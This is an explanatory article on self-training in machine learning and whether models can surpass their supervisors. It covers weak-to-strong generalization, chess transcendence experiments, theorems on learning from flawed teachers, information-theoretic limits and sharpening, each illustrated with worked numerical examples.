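# Self-training in machine learning and whether models can surpass their supervisors

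## What it means for a model to surpass its supervisor

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from its own outputs, usually after a filter removes some of them. Engineers tried the idea as early as the 1960s, and developers of large language models now use versions of it to improve mathematical reasoning. Much of the current interest comes from a worry that ordinary supervised learning may limit models to human accuracy. In supervised learning, people supply the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers agree with theirs. A model that agreed with them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

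In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) ask whether models can ever pass human level if human intelligence permanently limits their supervision. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, were pessimistic about models that mostly imitate people. They wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company focused on learning by trial and error, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

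### Labels, training methods and the loop

A label is the answer to a training example, such as "spam" for an email or "1776" for the question "what is 37 × 48?". The ground-truth label is the one researchers take as correct when they score a model. A pseudo-label is a label produced by a model and then used to train a model. The supervisor is whatever supplies the training signal. It may be a person, a weaker model, a program or the model itself.

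A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text, typically from a very large collection of human writing, and has not yet been trained for particular tasks. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or program gives the output a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The person or program has to recognise a right answer but doesn't have to write one. In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of a usually stronger model called the teacher.

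Most self-training follows the same five steps:

1. Start from a base model, or from a small set of human examples, rules or instructions (the seed data).
2. Have the model produce outputs, such as labels for unlabelled emails or attempts at problems.
3. Score the outputs and drop or down-weight the bad ones.
4. Train the model on what remains.
5. Go back to producing outputs, now with the updated model.

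Suppose a model asked for 37 × 48 gives eight answers: 1766 four times, the correct 1776 three times, and 1676 once. A person marking by hand will probably keep the three correct answers but may also accept a 1766, and would miss more errors if the factors had twelve digits each. A calculator keeps only the correct answers, however long the factors are, because it is an external check, a test that does not depend on the model's output. If the model instead scores its own answers by keeping the most common one, the filter keeps the four 1766s, and the next round of training makes that mistake more likely. Had 1776 come up four times and 1766 three, the same rule would have made the model more reliable on this problem. Scoring by majority therefore helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right and does harm on the others.

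Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement if it runs without ongoing human annotation and each round builds on the one before. They allow outside components such as teacher models and checking programs, so a loop that uses a calculator qualifies. "Closed loop" is a narrower term for a process in which every label, score and correction comes from the model being trained.

Researchers often call these loops "bootstrapping", a word with two other technical meanings. In statistics, it means drawing repeated samples from one dataset to estimate how uncertain a result is. In reinforcement learning, it also means updating one estimate of future reward from another. "Self-improvement" is ambiguous too. It can mean either a model learning from its own labels or AI systems doing the engineering and research behind their successors.

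### Beating the labels, the oracle or the best people

A claim that a model has surpassed its supervisor can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as if it proved the others.

In the weakest sense, a model surpasses its supervisor when it matches the ground truth more often than the labels it was trained on do.

A more demanding claim is that the student matches oracle supervision. Here the comparison is with the same model after the same training run, but with ground-truth labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call that model's score the strong ceiling, and they measure how close a student gets to it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

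PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − weak supervisor's score)

If a weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the oracle-supervised model 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5. The student is 15 points more accurate than its supervisor, but flaws in the labels kept it from making the other half of the possible 30-point gain.

People usually care about the claim that the model beats the best humans at the task. Neither of the other two claims implies this. A student can match its oracle-supervised twin and still perform poorly if the twin also performs poorly.

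A chess model can outplay the people whose games it learned from and still fall well short of the best players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, similar to language models, to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each network saw only games by players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It was given the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. In matches against the chess engine Stockfish, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player whose games they had trained on. That rating is still modest, since Lichess has enough players rated between 1900 and 2000 for other researchers to have trained a chess bot on their games alone.

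The ceiling argument holds when a network draws its moves at random with the probabilities it learned, but it can fail when the sampling temperature is lowered. A network that fits its data perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities with which the players would choose it. If it draws moves with those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, which cannot exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their setting. The sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. Near zero, the network nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on the sensible move, so the vote removes many of the blunders. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance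 of winning from 37.8 to about 40 percent on average, with most of the gain in a small number of positions.

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data lacked variety, and they measured less variety in the moves from games with the higher cap. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Results from three rating caps are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation fits the mathematics, since a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of human experts.

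### Where an improvement can come from

When a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, the extra accuracy has three possible sources, and a real system may draw on all of them.

One way a model can surpass its supervisor is by using knowledge that is already in the data or the base model but is scattered or buried under errors. To control exactly what each expert knew, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a set of connected facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who wrote about them. Each expert had the right answer for only 20 percent of the facts. GPT-2, a small language model, was fine-tuned on the writings of 100 such experts and answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. As in the chess experiment, the experts' correct statements agreed with one another, while their errors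 varied. When the model sampled its answers freely, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

That result depends on errors that are independent by construction, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They describe two other ways a model can surpass its supervisors. In one, experts write mostly about what they know, so the correct version of each fact is also the common one. In the other, the model combines facts that no single expert knows together. If one source gives a person's birthplace and another gives that town's mayor, a model trained on both may be able to name the mayor of the person's birthplace, using information that was already in the data but not in either source alone.

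An external check adds new information. The calculator in the multiplication example could reject an answer that the model and every human marker had accepted. The rules of a game also provide information when they determine who has won. A person who scores outputs adds information too, but only as far as that person can judge, so the supervisor's ability may still limit the model.

The remaining source is computation used for search. A chess program usually plays better when it examines thousands of continuations before moving than when it plays its first guess. Training it to predict the move that the search chose improves its first guesses, which in turn improve later searches. Search works out consequences of the rules that the program had not yet computed, without adding new facts about chess. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan,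 describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that combined search with the external check of the rules. It reached superhuman strength without any human games, so it had no human labels to surpass.

A closed loop has no external check. Whatever it gains must come from knowledge already present or from extra computation.

### Elicitation and new ability

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. It is central to Burns and colleagues' hopes for human oversight of very capable systems, because a weak supervisor does not need to teach a strong model anything if the labels are good enough to draw out what the model has already learned. It is hard to tell from a rise in accuracy whether training elicited an ability or created one, because either would produce the same rise.

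The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model with a pass@1 of 2 percent on a problem has a pass@64 of about 73 percent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets a rise in pass@1 with no change in pass@k at large k as a shift in probability towards answers that the base model could already produce. It interprets training as having expanded the range of problems the model can solve if the trained model solves problems that the base model failed within the same large number of samples.

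*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the test to a small mathematics model. The experiment isolates 29 school-level word problems that the base model got wrong with its most probable answer and got right after reinforcement learning. Sampled 64 times on each, the untouched base model solved all 29. Even a single random sample was correct 23.5 percent of the time. On those problems the training made the right answer the likely one; it did not make it possible. (The test is a little generous to the base model, since a correct final number can follow from faulty reasoning.)

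One reason to expect this pattern is that reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that earn a reward, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to strengthen. The model's coverage, which is the probability it gives to good answers before the loop starts, therefore limits what the loop can reach. A student in distillation does not face that limit, because the teacher supplies answers from outside. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that distillation from a stronger teacher raises pass@k.

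*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by combining skills it already has. In this view, reinforcement learning on simple sub-tasks that the model can already solve builds long chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It completes the whole chain about once in 27,000 attempts, so 64 samples will almost never contain a solution. If training raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, the model completes the chain 36 percent of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the ability to solve the problem would look new in any test with a practical number of samples. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many samples to allow. Language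 models give some tiny probability to almost any text, so the claim that a base model could never have produced a solution nearly always means that it would not do so within a given number of samples.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when the original training text had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks mostly test tasks that the training text covered heavily, which would explain why studies that use them tend to find that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model already had. The question is still open, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes it as debated.

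### What different studies can establish

A theorem can prove, under stated assumptions, that a student must beat its teacher or that it cannot. The chess averaging argument holds for any group of players, but it assumes that data is unlimited and that all players face the same positions. Whether real labels satisfy a theorem's assumptions is an empirical question.

In a hidden-label experiment, researchers withhold the ground truth during training and use it only for scoring. This lets them measure exactly how far a student outperforms its labels and how close it comes to oracle supervision, even when the self-training loop starts from a handful of examples or has no outside supervisor. They cannot easily show a model beating the best people, because someone had to know the answers to score it. Burns and colleagues also point out that their strong models had already been trained on a great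 deal of competent human work, so human-level ability may have been unusually easy to elicit, and superhuman ability may be harder to elicit.

Games and formal proofs can show superhuman performance because the rules or a proof checker settle the result without a human judge. They don't show whether a model can surpass humans at tasks such as legal advice, where no such check exists. Experiments on language models that learn from checked answers fall between these two cases, and they need a measure such as pass@k to distinguish new ability from elicitation of existing ability. An independent test matters even more when a model learns from its own judgements, because if another model does the final scoring, a higher score may reflect only that model's preferences.

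Deployed systems are the best evidence of how capable models have become, but they are poor evidence of why, because developers usually change the data, the model's size and the training method all at once between releases.

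## Theorems on learning from a flawed teacher

The chess networks beat the players they imitated because choosing the most probable move worked like a majority vote. For example, if eleven people each label an email correctly 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. (The chance that exactly k of the eleven are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), and these chances add up to 0.922 for k from 6 to 11.) If all eleven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. The majority's accuracy therefore depends on whether people make the same mistakes, as well as how often they make them.

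A student usually gets only one label per example, but it can still learn from something like a majority vote across similar examples. If it doesn't memorise each example separately, it has to treat similar ones alike, and the label that best fits a group is the one most of its members have.

This vote differs from the one among eleven people because a teacher model's mistakes are not random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a fixed teacher gets the same inputs wrong every time, so the standard theory of randomly corrupted labels does not apply. The outcome depends on whether the inputs the teacher gets wrong resemble inputs it gets right.

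### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a condition called expansion. Take all possible inputs of one true class, such as photos of dogs. Two photos are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical. For a set of photos V, let P(V) be its share of all dog photos, and let N(V) be the set containing V and all its neighbours. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion, for some c greater than 1, if every set V with P(V) ≤ a also satisfies

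P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1}

Wei and colleagues assume that no small group of dog photos is cut off from the rest, and that photos from different classes are rarely neighbours. They train the student to fit the teacher's labels and to give neighbours the same label.

Suppose the teacher labels 10 percent of dog photos as cats, and c is 4. The mislabelled photos and their neighbours then make up at least 40 percent of dog photos, so at least 30 percent are correctly labelled neighbours of a mistake. A student that copies the mistakes and treats neighbours alike must call those photos cats too, which contradicts at least 30 percent of the teacher's labels. Calling every photo a dog contradicts only 10 percent, so the student fits the teacher's labels better by correcting the mistakes. If c is 1.5, only 5 percent are guaranteed to be correctly labelled neighbours, so copying the mistakes could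 contradict fewer labels than correcting them.

Wei and colleagues also prove a version with no teacher. If expansion and separation hold, a classifier that gives neighbouring examples the same label and uses every label often enough will find the true classes. A teacher would only have to name them, for example by identifying which one is "dog".

Lang and colleagues extended the theory to teachers that leave some inputs unlabelled. They distinguish two effects:

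- Pseudo-label correction: the student is more accurate than the teacher's labels on the inputs that the teacher labelled.
- Coverage expansion: the student also does well on inputs that the teacher did not label.

The running example is a teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The table describes a small invented neighbourhood graph for such a teacher. All five reviews are in fact positive, and links join reviews that the student treats as similar.

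| Review | Linked to | Teacher's label | Student's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "An incredible ghost story" | D | positive | positive |
| B: "An incredible film about a murder" | D, E | positive | positive |
| C: "Incredible, I cried" | D, E | positive | positive |
| D: "A horrible crime, a superb film" | A, B, C | negative | positive |
| E: "Superb, I cried" | B, C | none | positive |

A student that gives linked reviews the same label has to label all five positive or all five negative. Labeling them positive contradicts the teacher once, at D, and labeling them negative contradicts it three times, so the student labels them positive. Labeling D positive is pseudo-label correction, and labeling E positive is coverage expansion. If D were linked only to another positive review containing "horrible", the student could label both negative without contradicting any correct label, and the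 teacher's mistake would go uncorrected.

For pseudo-label correction, Lang and colleagues prove a bound that applies to each true class separately. Let α be the teacher's error rate on the inputs it labels, and let m be the rate at which the student disagrees with those labels. If the student treats neighbours alike everywhere, and some limits on m and on the size of the groups hold, then

student's error ≤ m + α × (1 − 1.5c)

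Here c, defined slightly differently, measures how strongly groups of correctly labelled inputs connect to the mislabelled ones. Without any connection, the best general guarantee is m + α, which is never better than the teacher's own error rate. With α and m both at 20 percent and c at 0.9, the bound is 13 percent, so the student must beat its teacher. Inputs where the student labels neighbours differently add a penalty. The earlier theory required the student to give most inputs the same label as all their neighbours. Lang and colleagues require agreement with only most of the neighbours, provided that the links between groups do not depend on a few rare examples.

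They tested the bound on film reviews from the website IMDb, using the two-word rule as teacher. The student was a simple linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of each review. The results, taking the worst of five training runs, differed between the two classes:

| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
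| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews and did slightly worse than it on positive ones, as the bounds had indicated. On reviews containing neither word, the student's error was 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test used only one dataset and one very crude teacher, but it was fairly demanding because the theory had to predict which class the student would improve on and which it would not.

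### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number and the penalty is the squared error. They call the student's average squared disagreement with its teacher the misfit, and they prove that under certain assumptions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount that their predictions still differ after training. In the geometric proof, each possible prediction rule is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. W is the teacher, Y is the truth and S is the student. The rules available to the student form a region, and training picks the point S in that region closest to W, called the projection of W onto the region.

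The proof assumes that Y lies in the region and that the region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Moving a small fraction t of the way from S towards Y therefore gives another available rule, S + t(Y − S). This rule cannot be closer to W than S is, since S is the closest. Writing E for the average over inputs, that gives

t² E[(Y − S)²] + 2t E[(Y − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0

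Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(Y − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0. The teacher's error can be expanded as

E[(Y − W)²] = E[(Y − S)²] + E[(S − W)²] + 2E[(Y − S)(S − W)]

The last term is not negative, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. This is the Pythagorean theorem with an inequality in place of the equality, because the angle at S is at least a right angle.

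For example, suppose four flats are each worth 10 units but look identical to the student, so it must give them all the same price. The teacher prices them at 12, 9, 13 and 10, so its average squared error is (4 + 1 + 9 + 0)/4 = 3.5. The student fits these prices best by choosing their mean, 11, which gives a misfit of (1 + 4 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The student's squared error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit (3.5 − 2.5). If the teacher had priced all four flats at 13, the student would have copied that price with no misfit, and its error would have been the same as the teacher's.

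Now suppose that 12, 9, 13 and 10 are the flats' true values, so the teacher is perfect, but the flats differ in a way that the student's inputs do not show. The student still answers 11 and the misfit is still 2.5, but now all of it is error that the student has added. The bound fails because the truth is no longer among the rules available to the student. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal when they swapped the roles of their weak and strong networks. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. A large misfit is therefore evidence of improvement only if there is a separate reason to think that the student can represent the truth.

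The convexity assumption holds when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only its last linear layer, because the average of two linear rules is also a linear rule. It generally fails when they train the whole network. The proof also assumes that training finds the best rule for the full population of inputs. A second theorem allows for finite data and for a truth that lies slightly outside the student's region, but it adds error terms. The finite-data terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes sixteen times as many examples.

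These extra terms can be large. When Charikar and colleagues predicted properties of molecules, the gain broadly tracked the misfit, but the simple bound did not hold exactly. On a solubility dataset, the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative for four of the eight weak teachers, so it could not be a valid bound on a squared error. The difference was more useful for ranking teachers, since the teacher with the smallest difference produced the best student on two of three datasets. The gain also tracked the misfit in small synthetic experiments where the student's region was not convex, which suggests that convexity matters more to the proof than to the effect.

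### Removing the convexity assumption

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the bound to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They handled non-convex regions by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models. The averaging adds an error term that vanishes as k grows, but developers normally want a single model rather than an average of many.

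Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the assumptions of convexity and of a student that can represent the truth. They average over training runs instead of projecting. They imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, with new data for the teacher and new randomness for the student, and average the teachers' predictions across all the runs that end with the same student. They call this average the posterior mean teacher.

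Suppose a flat is worth 10, and the teachers in three such runs priced it at 8, 12 and 13. Their mean is 11 and their average squared error is (4 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5.67. This is the sum of their spread around the mean, which is (9 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 4.67, and the squared error of the mean, which is 1. If the student also answers 11, its misfit with the teachers equals their spread, so its error is again the teachers' error minus the misfit. This identity holds for any set of numbers, so the argument does not require a convex region.

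Real students will not match the posterior mean teacher exactly. For squared error, the general result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

ε = 2 × √(student's error) × √(average squared distance from the student to the posterior mean teacher)

Every quantity here is an average over runs, so a particular student could still do worse than its teacher. We usually can't compute ε, because it depends on the student's true error and on an average over teachers that were never trained. Xu and colleagues have in effect replaced an assumption about the student's region with a residual that may be large.

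They do give one case where ε vanishes. The teacher is a linear model, and the student is a much wider linear model on random features, trained on fewer pseudo-labels than the input has dimensions. If B is the variance of the teacher's predictions across runs and γ is the number of pseudo-labels divided by the number of dimensions, the misfit approaches B(1 − γ) as the dimensions, pseudo-labels and student width all grow. In this limit, when γ is one half, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least half of B. This case is very favourable to the student because, under the theorem's scaling, the part of the teacher's prediction that stays the same between runs shrinks to zero. The teacher's predictions are then almost pure noise, so the student benefits from discarding nearly any part of them.

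Xu and colleagues ran experiments closer to practice, using GPT-2 and Qwen language models. They trained several weak teachers on separate data and found that students learning from the teachers' averaged predictions had consistently lower test loss than students of a single teacher. Most of the improvement came from lower variance, as the theory would suggest. But bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over runs, was considerably larger than the variance. Averaging teachers left most of the loss in place because it cannot correct errors that all the teachers share.

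### Training time and the number of pseudo-labels

The misfit theorems describe a finished student but don't explain why ordinary training would produce one. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze how two small image-recognition networks train. Each artificial image has two patches that carry information about the label and one that is noise. Some informative patterns are easy and others are hard. The teacher is linear and can do no better than chance on images that contain only hard patterns, because these appear with either sign and their effects on a linear rule cancel. The student has two layers and can in principle classify every image correctly.

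The student can learn hard patterns from images that also contain easy ones, because the teacher tends to label these images correctly using the easy patterns. The student can then recognise images with only hard patterns, where its teacher was guessing. The proof by Oh and colleagues requires a large enough share of mixed images.

They prove that, with abundant data, the student reaches nearly zero error on new images while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the pseudo-labels, because it has learned the patterns but not yet memorised the teacher's mistakes. In experiments, its accuracy fell back to about the teacher's level when they continued training until it fitted every pseudo-label, but they did not prove this result. A developer who saw only the pseudo-labels would see the fit improve throughout, with no sign that the student was getting worse.

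However, Oh and colleagues prove that when data is scarcer, a student can memorise all the pseudo-labels and still classify new images almost perfectly, as long as the dataset is not too small. It memorises the wrong labels using the noise patch of each image, which does not recur in new images. With even less data, the memorised noise outweighs the patterns and the student does badly. In the theories based on neighbours and misfit, a student improves by failing to fit its teacher's mistakes, but these results show that it can also improve by fitting them in a way that doesn't affect new inputs.

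In all these examples the student has some advantage, such as a better representation or a more flexible network. Zeinalpour and Najafi (September 2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can surpass its teacher without one. Their teacher and student are both linear models with p coefficients, trained by the same rule, and neither stops training early. The student trains on m new inputs labelled by the teacher. If m is at least p, those labels determine every coefficient and the student is an exact copy of the teacher. If m is smaller, many linear models fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

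A two-coefficient example shows how that can help. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, the teacher has learned y = x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the inputs typically have magnitudes of about 10 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The student is trained on the single input (10, 1), which the teacher labels 10.5. The smallest coefficients that fit this label are about 1.04 and 0.10, so the student keeps nearly all of the signal and loses most of the mistake. Its average squared error is about 0.17, compared with the teacher's 0.25. With a second input, the student would usually recover the teacher's rule exactly, including the mistake. If x₁ had been close to zero in the first input, the student would have lost the signal instead. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore study the average over random inputs.

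They find that the result depends on how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next. If the i-th direction has variance i^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, any m that is a fixed fraction of p improves on the teacher in the limit of large p. For α between 2 and about 2.4, m must exceed a critical fraction of p. In some cases the student wins in two separate ranges of m and loses in between. If every direction has the same variance, the student loses signal and error in equal proportion, and Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that it can't beat the teacher without an explicit penalty on large coefficients. (The ridge example of Xu and colleagues also has equal variances, but it includes such a penalty, and its teacher is so noisy that shrinking everything helps.)

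More pseudo-labels do not always harm a stronger student. Zeinalpour and Najafi study a second model, where the student has more random features than its teacher. They find one regime where m must lie in a limited range and another where extra pseudo-labels help if the student has enough features. They also cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. This result fits the theory, but it supports the mechanism only indirectly because language models are far more complicated than the theoretical models.

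### Which assumptions can be checked

Anyone with the two models can measure the misfit without ground-truth labels. But the flats example shows that the same misfit can be a gain or a loss, depending on whether the student can represent the truth. Checking that requires true answers, or at least a strong argument from the student's performance on similar tasks with known answers.

Expansion has a similar problem. Lang and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from a finite sample, since only the groups of inputs that the student might get wrong have to be well connected. Their procedure still needs true labels to separate the teacher's correct labels from its mistakes. It also needs neighbouring inputs, which they generated with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the exact worst-connected group is computationally intractable, so they trained the student on many different samples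 and took the lowest expansion value they found. They may have missed a worse group, so the estimate can be too optimistic. On a task where no human knows the answers, expansion might well hold, but nobody could confirm it with this procedure.

If the student can fit the teacher's mistakes as easily as the correct labels, the guarantees no longer hold. Lang and colleagues give a simple example with their two-word teacher. A student that only counts words can put a positive weight on "incredible", a negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones, and has to guess on all other reviews. In their experiment, a richer text representation helped because it made the rule "contains the word horrible" harder to express than the overall sentiment.

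A stronger student does not necessarily have that protection. Suppose human graders consistently mark confident wrong answers as correct. Those answers resemble one another, so most of a mislabelled answer's neighbours carry the same wrong label. A capable language model could easily learn to recognise confident writing, perhaps more easily than correct answers. It would then reproduce the graders' labels with almost no misfit, and extra examples graded in the same way would only reinforce the mistake. The theorems can't determine whether real models learn human errors more easily than the truth, but Burns and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 and much weaker supervisors address a version of that question.

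## Theorems on learning from one's own output

A model that trains on its own outputs starts with no advantage over its teacher, unlike most of the students in the theorems on flawed teachers. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, seems to show that such a model can't gain anything.

### The data-processing objection

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the truth about a task, such as the correct answers to a set of questions, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be a model's parameters before and after a round of self-training. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out the argument, which has four steps:

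1. The model's outputs depend only on Z₁ and random noise.
2. Z₂ depends only on those outputs and more noise.
3. The noise carries no information about X.
4. Z₂ therefore has no connection to X except through Z₁, and in that case I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁).

The inequality follows from writing the information that Z₁ and Z₂ jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Z₁) + I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₂) + I(X; Z₁ | Z₂)

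The second term on the left is the information Z₂ adds about X when Z₁ is already known, which is zero by the first three steps. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z₂) is at most I(X; Z₁). Fine-tuning normally starts from the old parameters rather than from the outputs alone, but *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for that case.

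The limit rises if an outside signal S, such as a calculator's verdict, enters the loop:

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁)

The added term is the information S provides about the truth beyond what the parameters already contain. Fresh unlabelled data can also provide such information. For example, in Wei and colleagues' result without a teacher, the clustering of real examples carried information about the true classes.

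Li and colleagues expect performance to decline when no outside signal enters, because finite samples and imperfect training lose some information in every round. They repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts, and it became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it was judging stayed the same.

The inequality limits information, not accuracy, so it does not imply that a model trained on its own output must get worse. A model's parameters can contain enough information to identify the right answer even if the model usually produces a wrong one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training can make that information easier to reach, so its benefit is computational rather than statistical. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026),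 which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can improve access to information already in the inputs, but argues that new empirical information has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, question whether mutual information is the right quantity. Under mutual information, everything that could be computed from Z₁ counts as already known, however long the computation would take. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned from only the rules of a game and a training algorithm, both short. With unlimited computing power, anyone could derive perfect play from the rules, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from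 data. Computation can increase epiplexity, which weakens the objection. But epiplexity doesn't distinguish useful structure from useless structure, so it doesn't show that any particular loop improves a model.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues start from the fact that checking a response can be easier than finding one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a program can compute the probability of any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable response is much harder, and in the worst case no efficient method is known.

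Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, can miss the most probable response. Suppose a response starts with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. A has three equally likely continuations, while B has the same continuation 90 percent of the time. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability 20 percent, but B followed by its usual continuation has probability 36 percent.

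A self-reward is a score for responses that comes from the base model alone. Sharpening is any training that moves the model towards responses with a high self-reward. The theorems use a very simple one:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x. A fully sharpened model always gives the response that is most probable under its base model. In practice, raising that response's probability above 50 percent is enough, because greedy decoding is then certain to find it.

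In a simplified example, each response consists only of a final answer. If the right answer has probability 40 percent and six wrong ones have 10 percent each, sharpening raises accuracy on that question from 40 percent to 100 percent. The model learns nothing new about the world, since it already ranked the right answer first. If instead one wrong answer has 50 percent and another has 10 percent, sharpening lowers accuracy from 40 percent to zero. The training algorithm has no information that distinguishes these questions. Over many questions, sharpening raises average accuracy if the most probable answer is right more often than a randomly sampled one.

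Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to sharpen a model. One is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tune the model on it. In the favourable example, this method selects the right answer whenever it appears in at least one sample, which happens 92 percent of the time with five samples and 99 percent with ten. After fine-tuning, the model can produce in one attempt an answer that previously took N samples to find.

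The other way is reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model. The algorithm maximises

average self-reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The best solution raises each of the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to add up to one. A smaller β therefore means a weaker penalty and more sharpening, as the two example questions show:

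| β | Accuracy when six wrong answers have 10% each | Accuracy when one wrong answer has 50% and another 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

### Coverage and exploration

The cost of sharpening depends on how often the base model already produces its most probable response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

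C = average over prompts of 1 / π(most probable response | prompt)

The coefficient C is small in both examples, at 2.5 and 2. But it can be large, because each long response may have a tiny probability and a few difficult prompts can dominate the average. If the most probable response has probability one half on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. C also does not depend on whether responses are correct, so a model with good coverage may be giving high probability to a wrong answer.

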